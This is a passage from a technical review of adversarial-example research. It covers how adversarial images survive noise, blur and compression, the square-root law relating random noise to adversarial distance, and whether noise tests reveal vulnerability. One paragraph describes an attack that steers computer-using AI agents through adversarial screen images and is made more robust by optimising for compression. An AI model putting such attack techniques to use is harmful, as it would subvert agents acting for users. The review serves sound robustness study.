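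| Standard deviation of noise | Luo and colleagues' attack | JSMA | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.5% | 98.25% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| 0.10 | 94.0% | 88.5% | 82.0% | 79.5% |
| 0.15 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 62.6% | 64.0% |
| 0.20 | 68.5% | 55.12% | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| 0.25 | 62.0% | 33.2% | 28.6% | 21.5% |

At the weakest noise (0.05), the attack by Luo and colleagues leads JSMA by only a quarter of a percentage point. At the strongest (0.25), 62% of its examples survive, nearly twice JSMA's share and almost three times FGSM's. Luo and colleagues don't state how many examples these percentages are based on. A few hundred per attack would be enough to make the gaps at 0.25 convincing. The lead at 0.05 would need about 20,000 independent examples per attack to be distinguishable from chance, and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images.

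JSMA came second in noise tolerance, although its perturbations were the easiest to see. Luo and colleagues attribute this ranking to its few large changes, which they expect to tolerate more noise than FGSM's many small ones. In a linear classifier, however, noise adds to the attacker's changes rather than erasing them, and it also alters the pixels the attacker left alone. Noise tolerance there depends on how far the whole perturbation moved the image past the decision boundary.

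The shared PSD limit is another possible explanation, because PSD gives a few large changes a lower score than many small ones. If the local standard deviation is 0.2 everywhere, an attack that turns four black pixels white has a PSD of 60 and an L2 length of 3.46. An attack that shifts every value equally can have a PSD of 70 with an L2 length of only 0.25. JSMA may therefore have made much longer perturbations than FGSM under the same limit. Luo and colleagues' own attack also benefits from the limit, because the attack favours textured regions, where PSD allows larger changes.

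In the experiment, the researchers' attack produced more durable examples than the other three at equal PSD. This doesn't isolate the effect of the probability gap, because they report neither the gaps nor the L2 lengths for the four attacks. A direct test would compare gap and survival across individual examples with perturbations of equal L2 length.

### Confident examples that do not survive

Kurakin and colleagues' photographs provide some evidence on whether adversarial examples with a large gap are more likely to survive. For each attack and perturbation size, they used a random set of 102 images and a filtered set of 102. In the filtered set, the classifier labelled every original correctly and assigned every adversarial version to a wrong class with a probability of at least 0.8. No other class can then have a probability above 0.2, so every filtered example has a gap of at least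 0.6.

If the gap predicted survival, the filtered examples should have survived more often. The table converts the published destruction rates into survival rates, using the untargeted count. The least-likely-class attack is an iterative attack that targets the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability.

| Attack | L-infinity limit | Survival, random set | Survival, filtered set |
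|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16/255 | 87.5% | 94.9% |
| FGSM | 2/255 | 38.9% | 50.5% |
| BIM | 16/255 | 59.6% | 40.0% |
| BIM | 2/255 | 28.3% | 19.2% |
| Least-likely class | 16/255 | 27.8% | 12.5% |
| Least-likely class | 2/255 | 17.9% | 6.9% |

Examples filtered for confidence survived more often than unfiltered ones for FGSM but less often for both iterative attacks, and the direction was the same at the two intermediate limits, 4/255 and 8/255. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through subtle adjustments that printing and photographing destroy. The samples are small and the two sets contain different images, so individual differences could be due to chance. Still, every example in the filtered sets has a gap of 0.6 or more, yet survival in those sets ranges from 12.5% to 94.9% at a limit of 16/255.

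In *DEEPSEC*, Ling and colleagues measured NTE and also how many of each attack's successful examples still succeeded after Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and after image compression. For targeted attacks, they counted the examples still classified as the target class. For the rest, they counted the examples still misclassified as any wrong class. Their blur and compression figures are therefore comparable only within each group.

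Two of the targeted attacks, T-MI-FGSM and Carlini–Wagner with its confidence setting κ at 20, have an NTE of 1.000, the highest possible. T-MI-FGSM takes repeated FGSM steps toward a target class and carries momentum from each step to the next. After compression, 99.3% of the T-MI-FGSM examples were still classified as the target class, but only 4.9% of the Carlini–Wagner examples were.

The Carlini–Wagner attack's NTE follows from its settings. With κ at 20, the nine other classes together have less than two parts in a hundred million of the probability in any successful example. With ten classes, a logit lead of 10 or more is already enough for NTE to round to 1.000, so at this setting NTE cannot be used to distinguish one successful example from another.

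The difference in survival probably comes from the size of the perturbations. Carlini–Wagner looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves the required lead, while T-MI-FGSM can use its whole L-infinity allowance. Carlini points out that *DEEPSEC* set this allowance at 0.1 and 0.2 for CIFAR-10, roughly three and six times what researchers usually study.

Carlini's other criticisms are reasons to be cautious about smaller differences in the same data. He found significant flaws in all four attack implementations he examined (FGSM, JSMA, BIM and PGD), and *DEEPSEC* gives no error ranges. When he ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. NTE and survival rates are calculated only from successful examples, so the images used can also change from run to run. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap between 99.3% and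 4.9%, which would be far outside the sampling error even with only 100 successes per attack.

Ling and colleagues' results show that NTE fails to predict whether adversarial examples from these two attacks survive compression. They did not test any adversarial examples with additive noise, so their results do not show how well NTE predicts tolerance of random noise, which it is named for.

### Noise, blur and compression compared

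Blur and JPEG compression can remove part of an adversarial perturbation, because blur averages away differences between neighbouring pixels and compression discards fine detail. Gaussian noise leaves the perturbation in place and adds unrelated changes to the pixels. An example far past the decision boundary could therefore withstand a lot of noise but still fail under compression if its perturbation is mostly fine detail.

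Some evidence suggests that tolerance of one disturbance carries over to others. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested an attack designed to keep working under Gaussian noise. Its examples also survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression much better than those from standard attacks, although the attack hadn't optimised for any of these. Luo and colleagues found similarly that 76% of their examples survived JPEG compression, compared with 52.3% for FGSM. In an experiment on 1,000 images, Kurakin and colleagues found that noise, blur and JPEG compression could each destroy many adversarial examples, with rates of up to 80–90% for iterative attacks. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples.

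The amount of noise that adversarial examples tolerate varies widely between settings. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes an attack on AI agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The attack kept most of its success under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2/255, but noise of 8/255 generally cut the success rate to a quarter or less. On a scale from 0 to 1, 8/255 is about 0.03, which is weaker than the mildest noise in Luo and colleagues' test. At least 82.5% of every attack's examples survived that mildest noise. The models, images and perturbations all differ, so a survival rate measured on classifiers of small images is a poor guide to current agents.

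How often adversarial images still work after being altered also depends on the model that receives them. After JPEG compression, the adversarial images in *RAID* with an L-infinity limit of 16/255 still fooled programs built on convolutional networks 55.6–83.2% of the time. For programs built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the range was 45.2–67.2%, down from 86.5–97.6% before compression. Doubling the limit to 32/255 raised the success rate after compression to 59.0–93.1% across the programs.

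Which attack looks more robust can depend on how the results are summarized. *GapAttack* (2026) compares a new attack with an older one on ImageBind, a model that represents images, text and other media in a common form. The researchers saved adversarial images at five stages of each attack and measured their success rate after JPEG compression. At its best stage, the new attack succeeded 35.0% of the time, compared with 31.0% for the older one. Averaged over the five stages, the rates were 23.2% for the new attack and 23.4% for the older one.

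Most of these tests used attacks that did not account for the disturbance, so they understate what an attacker could achieve by preparing for it. In the experiments on computer-using agents, the standard attack succeeded 22.6% of the time after JPEG compression at 75% quality. When the researchers included compression when optimising the attack, the rate rose to 41.3%.

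## How much random noise does it take to match an adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation of length 1.44 changes the toy network's label for the cat photograph. Random noise has to be about 55 times as long to have a one-in-six chance of changing the label. This factor depends on the number of pixel values, and Fawzi and colleagues showed that a similar factor applies to real networks if their decision boundaries are nearly flat.

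The adversarial distance is the distance from an image to the decision boundary in the most vulnerable direction. The random distance is how far the image can move along a randomly chosen line, in either direction, before its label first changes. Both distances measure how robust the classifier is on ordinary images, not how much noise an adversarial example tolerates. Lengths in this section are L2 unless stated otherwise.

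Researchers report accuracy under attacks of a fixed size more often than adversarial distance, but classifiers with the same accuracy can have different distances. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, give the example of two classifiers that both have 0% accuracy at the chosen attack size. One withstands every perturbation up to just below that size, while the other has no robustness at all.

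### Bounds on the adversarial distance

*A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier proofs that finding the exact distance for a neural network is NP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in general, so researchers try to bound the distance from above and below.

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, and the bound is loose if the attack overshoots the decision boundary. Siedel and colleagues found that the versions of PGD in a popular software library continued after the label had changed and used the full perturbation budget. They wrote a version that stops when the label first changes, ran a second attack as well, and kept the smaller perturbation for each image.

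An attack that stops early may not have crossed the boundary at its nearest point. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) make this objection to DeepFool in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method searches along the gradient for the crossing, with a limit on the error that holds only for images already close to the boundary.

Verification gives a lower bound on the adversarial distance by proving that no perturbation below a certain length changes the label. If an attack succeeds at length 0.5 and a proof rules out all perturbations shorter than 0.2, the adversarial distance is between 0.2 and 0.5.

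Such proofs take a lot of computation for large networks, so some researchers estimate the lower bound instead. The best-known estimator, CLEVER, bases its estimate on how steeply the logits change around the image. If the correct class leads by 2 and this lead can't shrink by more than 4 per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the label. CLEVER estimates the steepest slope by computing the gradient at random points around the image and fitting a statistical distribution to the largest values. If the samples miss the steepest region and the estimated slope is 1.6, CLEVER gives a distance of 1.25, although the true distance could be as short as 0.5.

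Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are not useful for finding its weaknesses. Attacks that follow gradients then find only large perturbations, and CLEVER also overestimates the distance, so the two results can agree even though both are too large.

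*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the method uses logits, which don't flatten out as probabilities do, and samples enough points that some will probably fall outside a small masked region. This makes an error less likely but still possible. The reply also treats networks that round their pixel values as a separate problem, because automatic differentiation can't compute the gradient of a staircase function.

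Vanishing gradients can also appear without any deliberate defence. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports them in networks trained far beyond the point of lowest test loss. Many gradients at points away from the decision boundary were exactly zero.

These errors affect any comparison with random noise. Suppose the true adversarial distance is 0.5 and the distance in some random direction is 25, a ratio of 50. If the best attack finds no perturbation shorter than 1, the measured ratio is 25, which makes random noise look twice as effective relative to an attack as it is.

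### The square-root law

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance r. Let n be the direction perpendicular to the boundary, as a vector of length 1. An attacker moves the image along n and reaches the boundary after a distance r. Moving along another unit vector v brings the image closer by only |n·v| per unit travelled, so it reaches the boundary after a distance

t = r / |n·v|.

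If v is random, all directions are equally likely, so n·v behaves like any single coordinate of v. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, which must be 1/d. A typical coordinate therefore has a size of about 1/√d, which gives

t ≈ √d · r.

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so the factor is 55.4. For the toy network, the distance in a typical random direction is 55.4 × 1.44 = 80. But pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so the largest possible perturbation, which turns an all-black image all white, has length 55.4. In almost every random direction, the cat photograph would leave the range of valid images before it reached the boundary.

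Real networks have much shorter adversarial distances. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured them on 100 CIFAR-10 images. For an ordinarily trained network, perturbations of length 0.1 cut accuracy from 95.25% to 51.43%, so the distance was 0.1 or less for almost half of the correctly classified images. For a distance of 0.1, the law predicts a random-direction distance of about 5.5. This corresponds to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value, because noise of length √d · r changes each value by about r.

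The distance to the boundary varies a lot between random directions. When d is large, √d times n·v closely follows a standard normal distribution, which gives the spread. For a CIFAR-10 image with a flat boundary, the median is 82 times the adversarial distance. About 5% of directions reach the boundary within 28 adversarial distances, and another 5% reach it only beyond 880. The mean is infinite because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary, so studies of single random directions should report the median.

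These figures allow movement in either direction along a line, but a random draw of noise points away from a flat boundary half the time. Gaussian noise whose standard deviation equals the adversarial distance crosses that boundary in 16% of draws. Researchers can also use this relationship to infer the distance from the error rate under noise.

### Perturbations that are partly random

Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who has only partial control over the perturbation. In their "semi-random" setting, m directions are drawn at random, and the attacker looks for the shortest successful perturbation in the subspace they span.

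The part of n that lies within this subspace has an average squared length of m/d. The attacker's best direction is along that part, so the distance to the boundary is about √(d/m) times the adversarial distance. This factor is √d when m = 1, which matches the law for a single random direction, and falls to 1 when m = d and the attacker has full control.

| Directions available (m), CIFAR-10 image | Share of all dimensions | Distance to a flat boundary, in adversarial distances |
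|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 55.4 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 17.5 |
| 31 | 1% | 10.0 |
| 307 | 10% | 3.2 |
| 768 | 25% | 2.0 |
| 3,072 | 100% | 1.0 |

With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only 10 times as long as the shortest one. This factor stays at 10 for larger images, but the factor for a single random direction keeps growing and reaches 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. A classifier can therefore withstand a lot of pure noise and still be vulnerable to a perturbation that is almost entirely random.

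Fawzi and colleagues illustrated this by hiding words in a photograph. They allowed only combinations of shifted and resized copies of "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which left the attacker one of every 228 dimensions. The law predicted that such a perturbation would have to be about 15 times larger than an unrestricted adversarial one. The best combination made the classifier return "pineapple", and the researchers could not tell the altered photograph from the original. The law assumes a random subspace, which these words do not form, so the example illustrates the law more than it tests it.

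### Curved boundaries and several classes

A random perturbation travels mostly sideways, parallel to the boundary, so the law requires the boundary to stay nearly flat over a long distance. If the boundary bends like a sphere of radius R, then at a sideways distance s it has moved away from its flat approximation by about s²/(2R). A perturbation in a random m-dimensional subspace has a length of about √(d/m) · r, which makes the deviation roughly

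(d/m) · r² / (2R).

This must be small compared with r, so R has to be large compared with (d/m) · r.

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues states the condition precisely. They define R as the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side, taken at the point where the fit is tightest. The condition is

R ≥ 5ζ · (d/m) · r,

where ζ is a correction for chance that is always at least 1 and approaches 1 as m grows. If an attacker controls 1% of the dimensions, R must be at least 500 adversarial distances. For a single random direction on a CIFAR-10 image, it must be at least 15,360, even before the correction.

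The law may still hold for a network that fails this condition, because the condition uses the most sharply curved point on the boundary. A boundary that bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others can be at nearly the same typical distance from the image as a flat one.

The theorem is also much more precise for large subspaces than for single directions. For a flat boundary between two classes, it guarantees with 90% probability that the distance is between 0.90 and 1.13 times the prediction when m is 250, but only between 0.31 and 33 times the prediction when m is 1.

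With more than two classes, the region that the classifier labels "cat" has corners where its boundary with "dog" meets its boundary with "ship". The curvature at a corner is infinite, even for a linear classifier, whose boundaries are flat. Fawzi and colleagues therefore apply the condition to each pair of classes separately. They leave out classes whose boundaries are so far away that the perturbation will almost certainly cross a nearer one first.

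Extra classes also make random noise more effective. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has flat boundaries with all nine other classes, at equal distances and in perpendicular directions. The adversarial distance is the same as with one boundary, but a random direction can now cross any of the nine. The median distance to the first crossing falls from 82 adversarial distances to 31. This is still of the same order as √d, but the factor of 55.4 is not exact for any particular classifier.

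### Tests of the law

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on LeNet, a small convolutional network, and on the larger VGG-F and VGG-19. For 1,000 images per network, they looked for the shortest successful perturbation within a random subspace and the shortest one overall. They divided the first length by the second, and then by the predicted factor of √(d/m), so a result of 1 means the prediction was exact. The table gives the mean and standard deviation.

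| Network and images | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

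The means stay between 1.00 and 1.10. A large spread is expected on MNIST because an image has only 784 values, so the smallest subspaces have about eight dimensions. Even a perfectly flat boundary would give a standard deviation of about 0.33 there. On ImageNet, the smallest subspaces have about 1,500 dimensions and a flat boundary would give only about 0.02, so the measured 0.06 and 0.08 probably reflect real differences between images, such as curved boundaries or several nearby classes.

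The smallest subspaces in this test contain 1% of the dimensions, so the table supports a factor of up to 10. The factor of 388 for a single random direction on ImageNet is an extrapolation. The researchers supported it with an example photograph and some two-dimensional slices, in which the decision boundaries looked nearly flat except at the corners between classes. Both lengths in each ratio come from a search similar to DeepFool. If the search overestimates both by the same proportion, the error cancels and doesn't show up in the table.

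Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the law by measuring how often PGD succeeded within random subspaces. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They plotted the success rate against the perturbation limit multiplied by √(m/d), and the curves for different subspace sizes almost coincided. An attacker with a quarter of the dimensions needs twice the L2 limit for the same success rate, as the law predicts.

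The factor differs for other norms. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, an attack's effect on a linear classifier grows in proportion to the number of values it can change. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the values therefore needs an ε 100 times as large, not 10 times. Godfrey and colleagues' L-infinity results follow this rule closely. The pattern holds only partly for perturbations limited by the sum of their absolute changes, where the best attack on a linear classifier changes only the value with the largest weight.

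### Newer and adversarially trained networks

*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) compares attacks on ResNet-50 with random noise at the same L-infinity limit. The paper tests up to 700,000 random perturbations per image and counts the image as misclassified if any of them causes an error. The error rate from noise was still far below that from the attacks, except at large limits. The law predicts this gap. If the boundary is flat, noise on a 224 by 224 image must be about 83 times as long as the adversarial distance before even one draw in 700,000 crosses it.

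A second experiment measured how closely random noise must align with an attack's direction to cause errors. Rossolini drew Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 per value, which has a length of about 388 on ImageNet. He then added a vector of chosen length in the attack's direction and rescaled the sum to the length of the original attack. The table shows how long the added vector had to be for 25% of the perturbed images to be misclassified. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches.

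| Network | FGSM, attack length 1 | FGSM, attack length 2 | PGD, attack length 1 | PGD, attack length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39 | 25 | 68 | 56 |
| VGG-16 | 27 | 17 | 60 | 50 |
| WideResNet-101 | 49 | 31 | 79 | 66 |
| ViT-B | 110 | 51 | 116 | 78 |

For PGD at length 1, the added vector makes up only 2–8% of the perturbation's squared length, and the rest is random. This fits the finding that mostly random perturbations can be dangerous if a small part is adversarial.

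The same figures also show departures from a flat boundary. If the boundary were flat, doubling the length of the perturbation would halve the required lean. Doubling it actually cut the required lean by 36–54% for FGSM but by only 16–33% for PGD. PGD takes many steps and can follow a curved route, so its final direction may no longer point straight at the nearest part of the boundary.

Paiton and colleagues found clearer evidence of curvature. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, up to 50 directions. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine flat boundaries around an image, so the search would find at most nine directions. In the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, a perturbation of length 0.25 in the tenth direction still changed the label of almost 90%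 of the images.

The square-root law could therefore overestimate how much noise such a network withstands. In the extreme case, the boundary would be equally close in every direction within a 50-dimensional subspace, and the rest of the perturbation would have no effect. A typical random perturbation would then reach the boundary at about 8 times the adversarial distance, instead of 55. The factor is probably higher than 8, because Paiton and colleagues found less extreme curvature in random subspaces than in those built from adversarial directions. They did not measure distances along random directions in the full image space, so their results don't show how large the error is.

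Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training made the boundaries of a ResNet-50 flatter. Flatter boundaries should make the law hold better, but the condition on curvature compares the radius R with the adversarial distance, and the training increases both. Perturbations of length 0.5 reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 90.83% to 65.4%, and perturbations of length 1 reduced it to 36.33%. The typical adversarial distance was therefore at least five times that of the ordinary network, so R would have to grow at least as much to make the condition easier to meet.

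For such a network, the law predicts that a typical random perturbation must change each pixel value by 0.5 to 1 to reach the boundary. Noise that strong would push many pixels past black or white. Clipping them to the valid range changes the perturbation's direction, so the single-direction law can't be tested directly on ordinary images with this network.

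## Can tests with random noise reveal that a classifier is vulnerable?

If a classifier makes mistakes on noisy copies of an image, it probably also has adversarial examples close to that image, as Ford and colleagues argue. But as Sutton and colleagues argue, a classifier can label thousands of noisy copies correctly and still fail under a small adversarial perturbation. These results look contradictory mainly because the two groups used noise of very different strengths relative to the adversarial distance.

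### The half-space model

Ford and colleagues call the inputs a classifier gets wrong its error set. For a linear classifier with two classes, the error set around a photograph is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. The half-space model is the assumption that this is roughly true of neural networks too.

Suppose the boundary lies at distance d from an image, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The noise therefore causes an error with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives

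d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below 50%, so the distance comes out positive.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate under noise with σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, this noise typically has a length of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54, or 24 times the distance to the error. The formula for d gives the same distance in any number of dimensions, but the typical length of the noise grows with the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, it would be only 0.17, less than the distance to the error.

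### Tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

To test the model, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error, which under the model lies at a distance of 2.33 times that noise level. They did this for CIFAR-10 networks trained on ordinary images, noisy images or adversarial examples, and for ImageNet networks trained with and without noise.

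Most images were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its errors were farther away than the model predicts. The attack had a maximum length of 1, so the test provides little information about images whose nearest error is farther away than that.

The flat-boundary model can fit single images less well. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an "indri" error at only 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, the network should have labelled about 38% of the noisy copies "indri". Ford and colleagues don't report the actual percentage.

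Their CIFAR-10 example appears to contain a slip. They report an error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 and a predicted distance of 0.081, but the formula gives 0.115 for that rate. A distance of 0.081 would correspond to an error rate of 2.1%. The attack found an error at 0.159, farther than either predicted distance.

Tests with random noise can also help identify defences that don't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression, denoising and random resizing. Other researchers had already shown that these defences make adversarial examples harder to find but don't remove them. None of the defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have given researchers reason to doubt them.

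The same test can make an effective defence look vulnerable. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small L-infinity perturbations, apparently by learning to round pixels to black or white. Yet its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the network violating the assumption that its decision boundary is roughly linear.

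### What follows without assuming a flat boundary

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for error sets of any shape. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The distance equals this limit when the error set is a half-space, the shape that keeps errors farthest from the typical noisy copy at a given error rate under noise.

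Ford and colleagues compared five networks with this limit by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacking every copy. The networks' median distances from the noisy copies to the errors were already close to the limit, so moving the errors much farther away would require a lower error rate under noise.

However, the theorem doesn't apply to the original image. A classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.54, give or take 0.07, so this classifier would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies. The typical noisy copy is 0.16 from an error, within the limit of 0.23, but the original is 5.71 away. Inferring that there is an adversarial example near the original image requires some assumption about the boundary's shape, which is why the experiments with PGD matter.

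### How random sampling misses the weakness

Sutton and colleagues trained separate networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. They attacked each test image by moving it along the gradient of the loss, and recorded the shortest move that changed the label. For each vulnerable image, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations at each of several sizes, which were multiples of the successful attack's length.

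In the median two-class problem, the attack worked on 89.96% of the correctly classified test images. Random perturbations up to five times as long as the adversarial ones changed the label of only 2.57% of these images. At ten times the length, they changed the label of 40.57%. An image counted if even one of 2,000 random perturbations changed its label, so the success rate of a single perturbation was usually far lower. In one example, 83 of the 2,000 perturbations (about 4%) changed the label of a cat, and 0.2% changed the label of an aeroplane.

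Random perturbations revealed vulnerability even less often on ImageNet. When they were ten times as long as the attack's perturbations, they changed the label on only 2.5% of vulnerable photographs for ResNet-50 and 1.4% for VGG-19. The attack had fooled VGG-19 on 97.07% of photographs. Random perturbations at most five times as long as the attack's caused virtually no errors.

To explain this, Sutton and colleagues constructed a simple model in which four properties hold together:

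- The classifier is accurate on unaltered data.
- Large random perturbations almost never change its answer.
- Almost every input has a small adversarial perturbation.
- The gradient of the loss points in the best direction for the attack.

In the model, the points of each class lie in a ball of radius 1. The two balls overlap almost completely, and their centres lie on either side of a flat boundary, each a small distance ε from it. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so most points are about ε from the boundary.

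For ε = 0.05, points spread evenly through the balls, and 150,528 dimensions (a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels), the bounds that Sutton and colleagues prove imply that misclassified points are extremely rare, but that an adversarial perturbation of length 0.1 causes an error on almost every point. The bounds imply that a random perturbation drawn from a ball of radius 1 causes an error with probability below 10⁻²⁰. Sutton and colleagues also prove more general bounds for curved boundaries, with conditions on how steeply the boundary can bend.

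Random noise can fail to reveal the weakness because of the gap ε, or margin. Sutton and colleagues show this with a second model, in which each class fills half a ball and the flat faces meet at the boundary. Typical points are so close to the boundary that random noise can push them across it. A random perturbation half as long as the ball's radius changes the label of about 15% of points in any number of dimensions. If each half-ball is set back from the boundary by 0.05 in 150,528 dimensions, the probability of a label change falls below 10⁻³⁰⁰. A margin too small to stop an attacker can therefore make a classifier look almost perfectly stable under noise.

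### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose an engineer adds noise with σ = 0.1 to an image 2,000 times and sees no errors. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is below about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. Φ⁻¹(0.0015) is −2.97, so under the half-space model, the test rules out only boundaries nearer than about 0.30. If the nearest adversarial example were at distance 0.5, it would take more than three million draws on average to see an error.

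Drawing more samples increases the excluded distance very slowly. A million error-free draws would raise it to 0.45, and a billion only to 0.58. Stronger noise excludes a larger distance with fewer draws. At σ = 0.5, 2,000 error-free draws would exclude flat boundaries up to 1.48 away. But noise this strong has a length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image, so for this to hold, the boundary would have to stay flat over a much longer distance. The noise may also make the image unrecognisable, in which case an error is little evidence about small perturbations.

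The effect of noise of a given length depends on the ratio of that length to the adversarial distance. The table shows the rates expected for a CIFAR-10 image if the boundary is flat, next to the median rates that Sutton and colleagues measured.

| Noise length, in adversarial distances | Error probability per draw, flat boundary | Chance of an error in 2,000 draws, flat boundary | Measured by Sutton and colleagues |
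|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | effectively 0 | 0.17% |
| 5 | below 10⁻²⁷ | effectively 0 | 2.57% |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.003% | 40.57% |
| 15 | 0.011% | 20% | not tested |
| 20 | 0.28% | 99.6% | not tested |
| 24 | 1% | nearly 100% | not tested |

The last row corresponds to Ford and colleagues' example. As the noise grows from 10 to 20 adversarial distances, the test goes from almost never finding an error to almost always finding one. Ford and colleagues used noise above this range, while Sutton and colleagues stopped at its lower end, so their findings are compatible.

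Sutton and colleagues conclude that the number of random samples needed to find the weakness grows exponentially with the dimension. This is true if the noise's length is a fixed multiple of the attack's length, but not if the noise has a fixed standard deviation per pixel value, because its length then grows with the square root of the dimension, as the square-root law requires. In practice, the engineer doesn't know the adversarial distance and so can't tell whether the noise is strong enough.

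### Why noise did better than predicted

The measured rates are far higher than a flat boundary would produce. With a flat boundary, noise ten times as long as the attack would change the labels of about 3 in 100,000 vulnerable images, but it changed the labels of two in five.

One likely reason is that the attack overestimated the adversarial distance. Sutton and colleagues searched along a single gradient direction, and they note that this gives only an upper bound on the distance. If the true distance for an image were about 0.6 times the measured one, 2,000 random noise draws at ten times the measured distance would have an even chance of finding an error. An overestimate of this size for two-fifths of the images would explain the 40.57%. At five times the measured distance, an even chance would require a true distance of about 0.3 times the measured one, and only a few per cent of images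 would need an overestimate that large.

This explanation is less convincing for ImageNet, where it would require the true distance to be less than a tenth of the measured one for roughly 2.5% of the vulnerable photographs.

Curved boundaries are the other likely reason. A boundary that bends towards the image farther out could be much easier for long perturbations to reach. Several flat boundaries around the image would not be enough, because matching the CIFAR-10 rate would take about 17,000 of them at the measured distance, in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The rates at ten times the attack's length ranged from 4.73% for deer and horses to 58.79% for dogs and trucks. The experiments don't separate the effects of curvature and a weak attack. Repeating them with a stronger attack would show how much of the gap remains.

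### Whether training on noise removes the weakness

If errors on noisy images and adversarial examples have a common cause, training on noisy images should reduce both. Ford and colleagues found that this training moderately improved adversarial robustness. But it doesn't eliminate errors on noisy images. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 was 99.9% accurate on noisy training images but only 77.5% accurate on noisy test images.

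The most favourable result is in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. Kindermans and Staats (2022) generated 66 million images of curves and trained a network to recognise which ones cross themselves. Adversarial perturbations of length 0.15 cut the network's accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. Adding Gaussian noise during training reduced adversarial errors by about 90%, and most of the remaining errors were on images that people would also find difficult. Unlimited, perfectly labelled training data is not available for natural photographs, and Kindermans and Staats found that the task became harder as the dimension grew.

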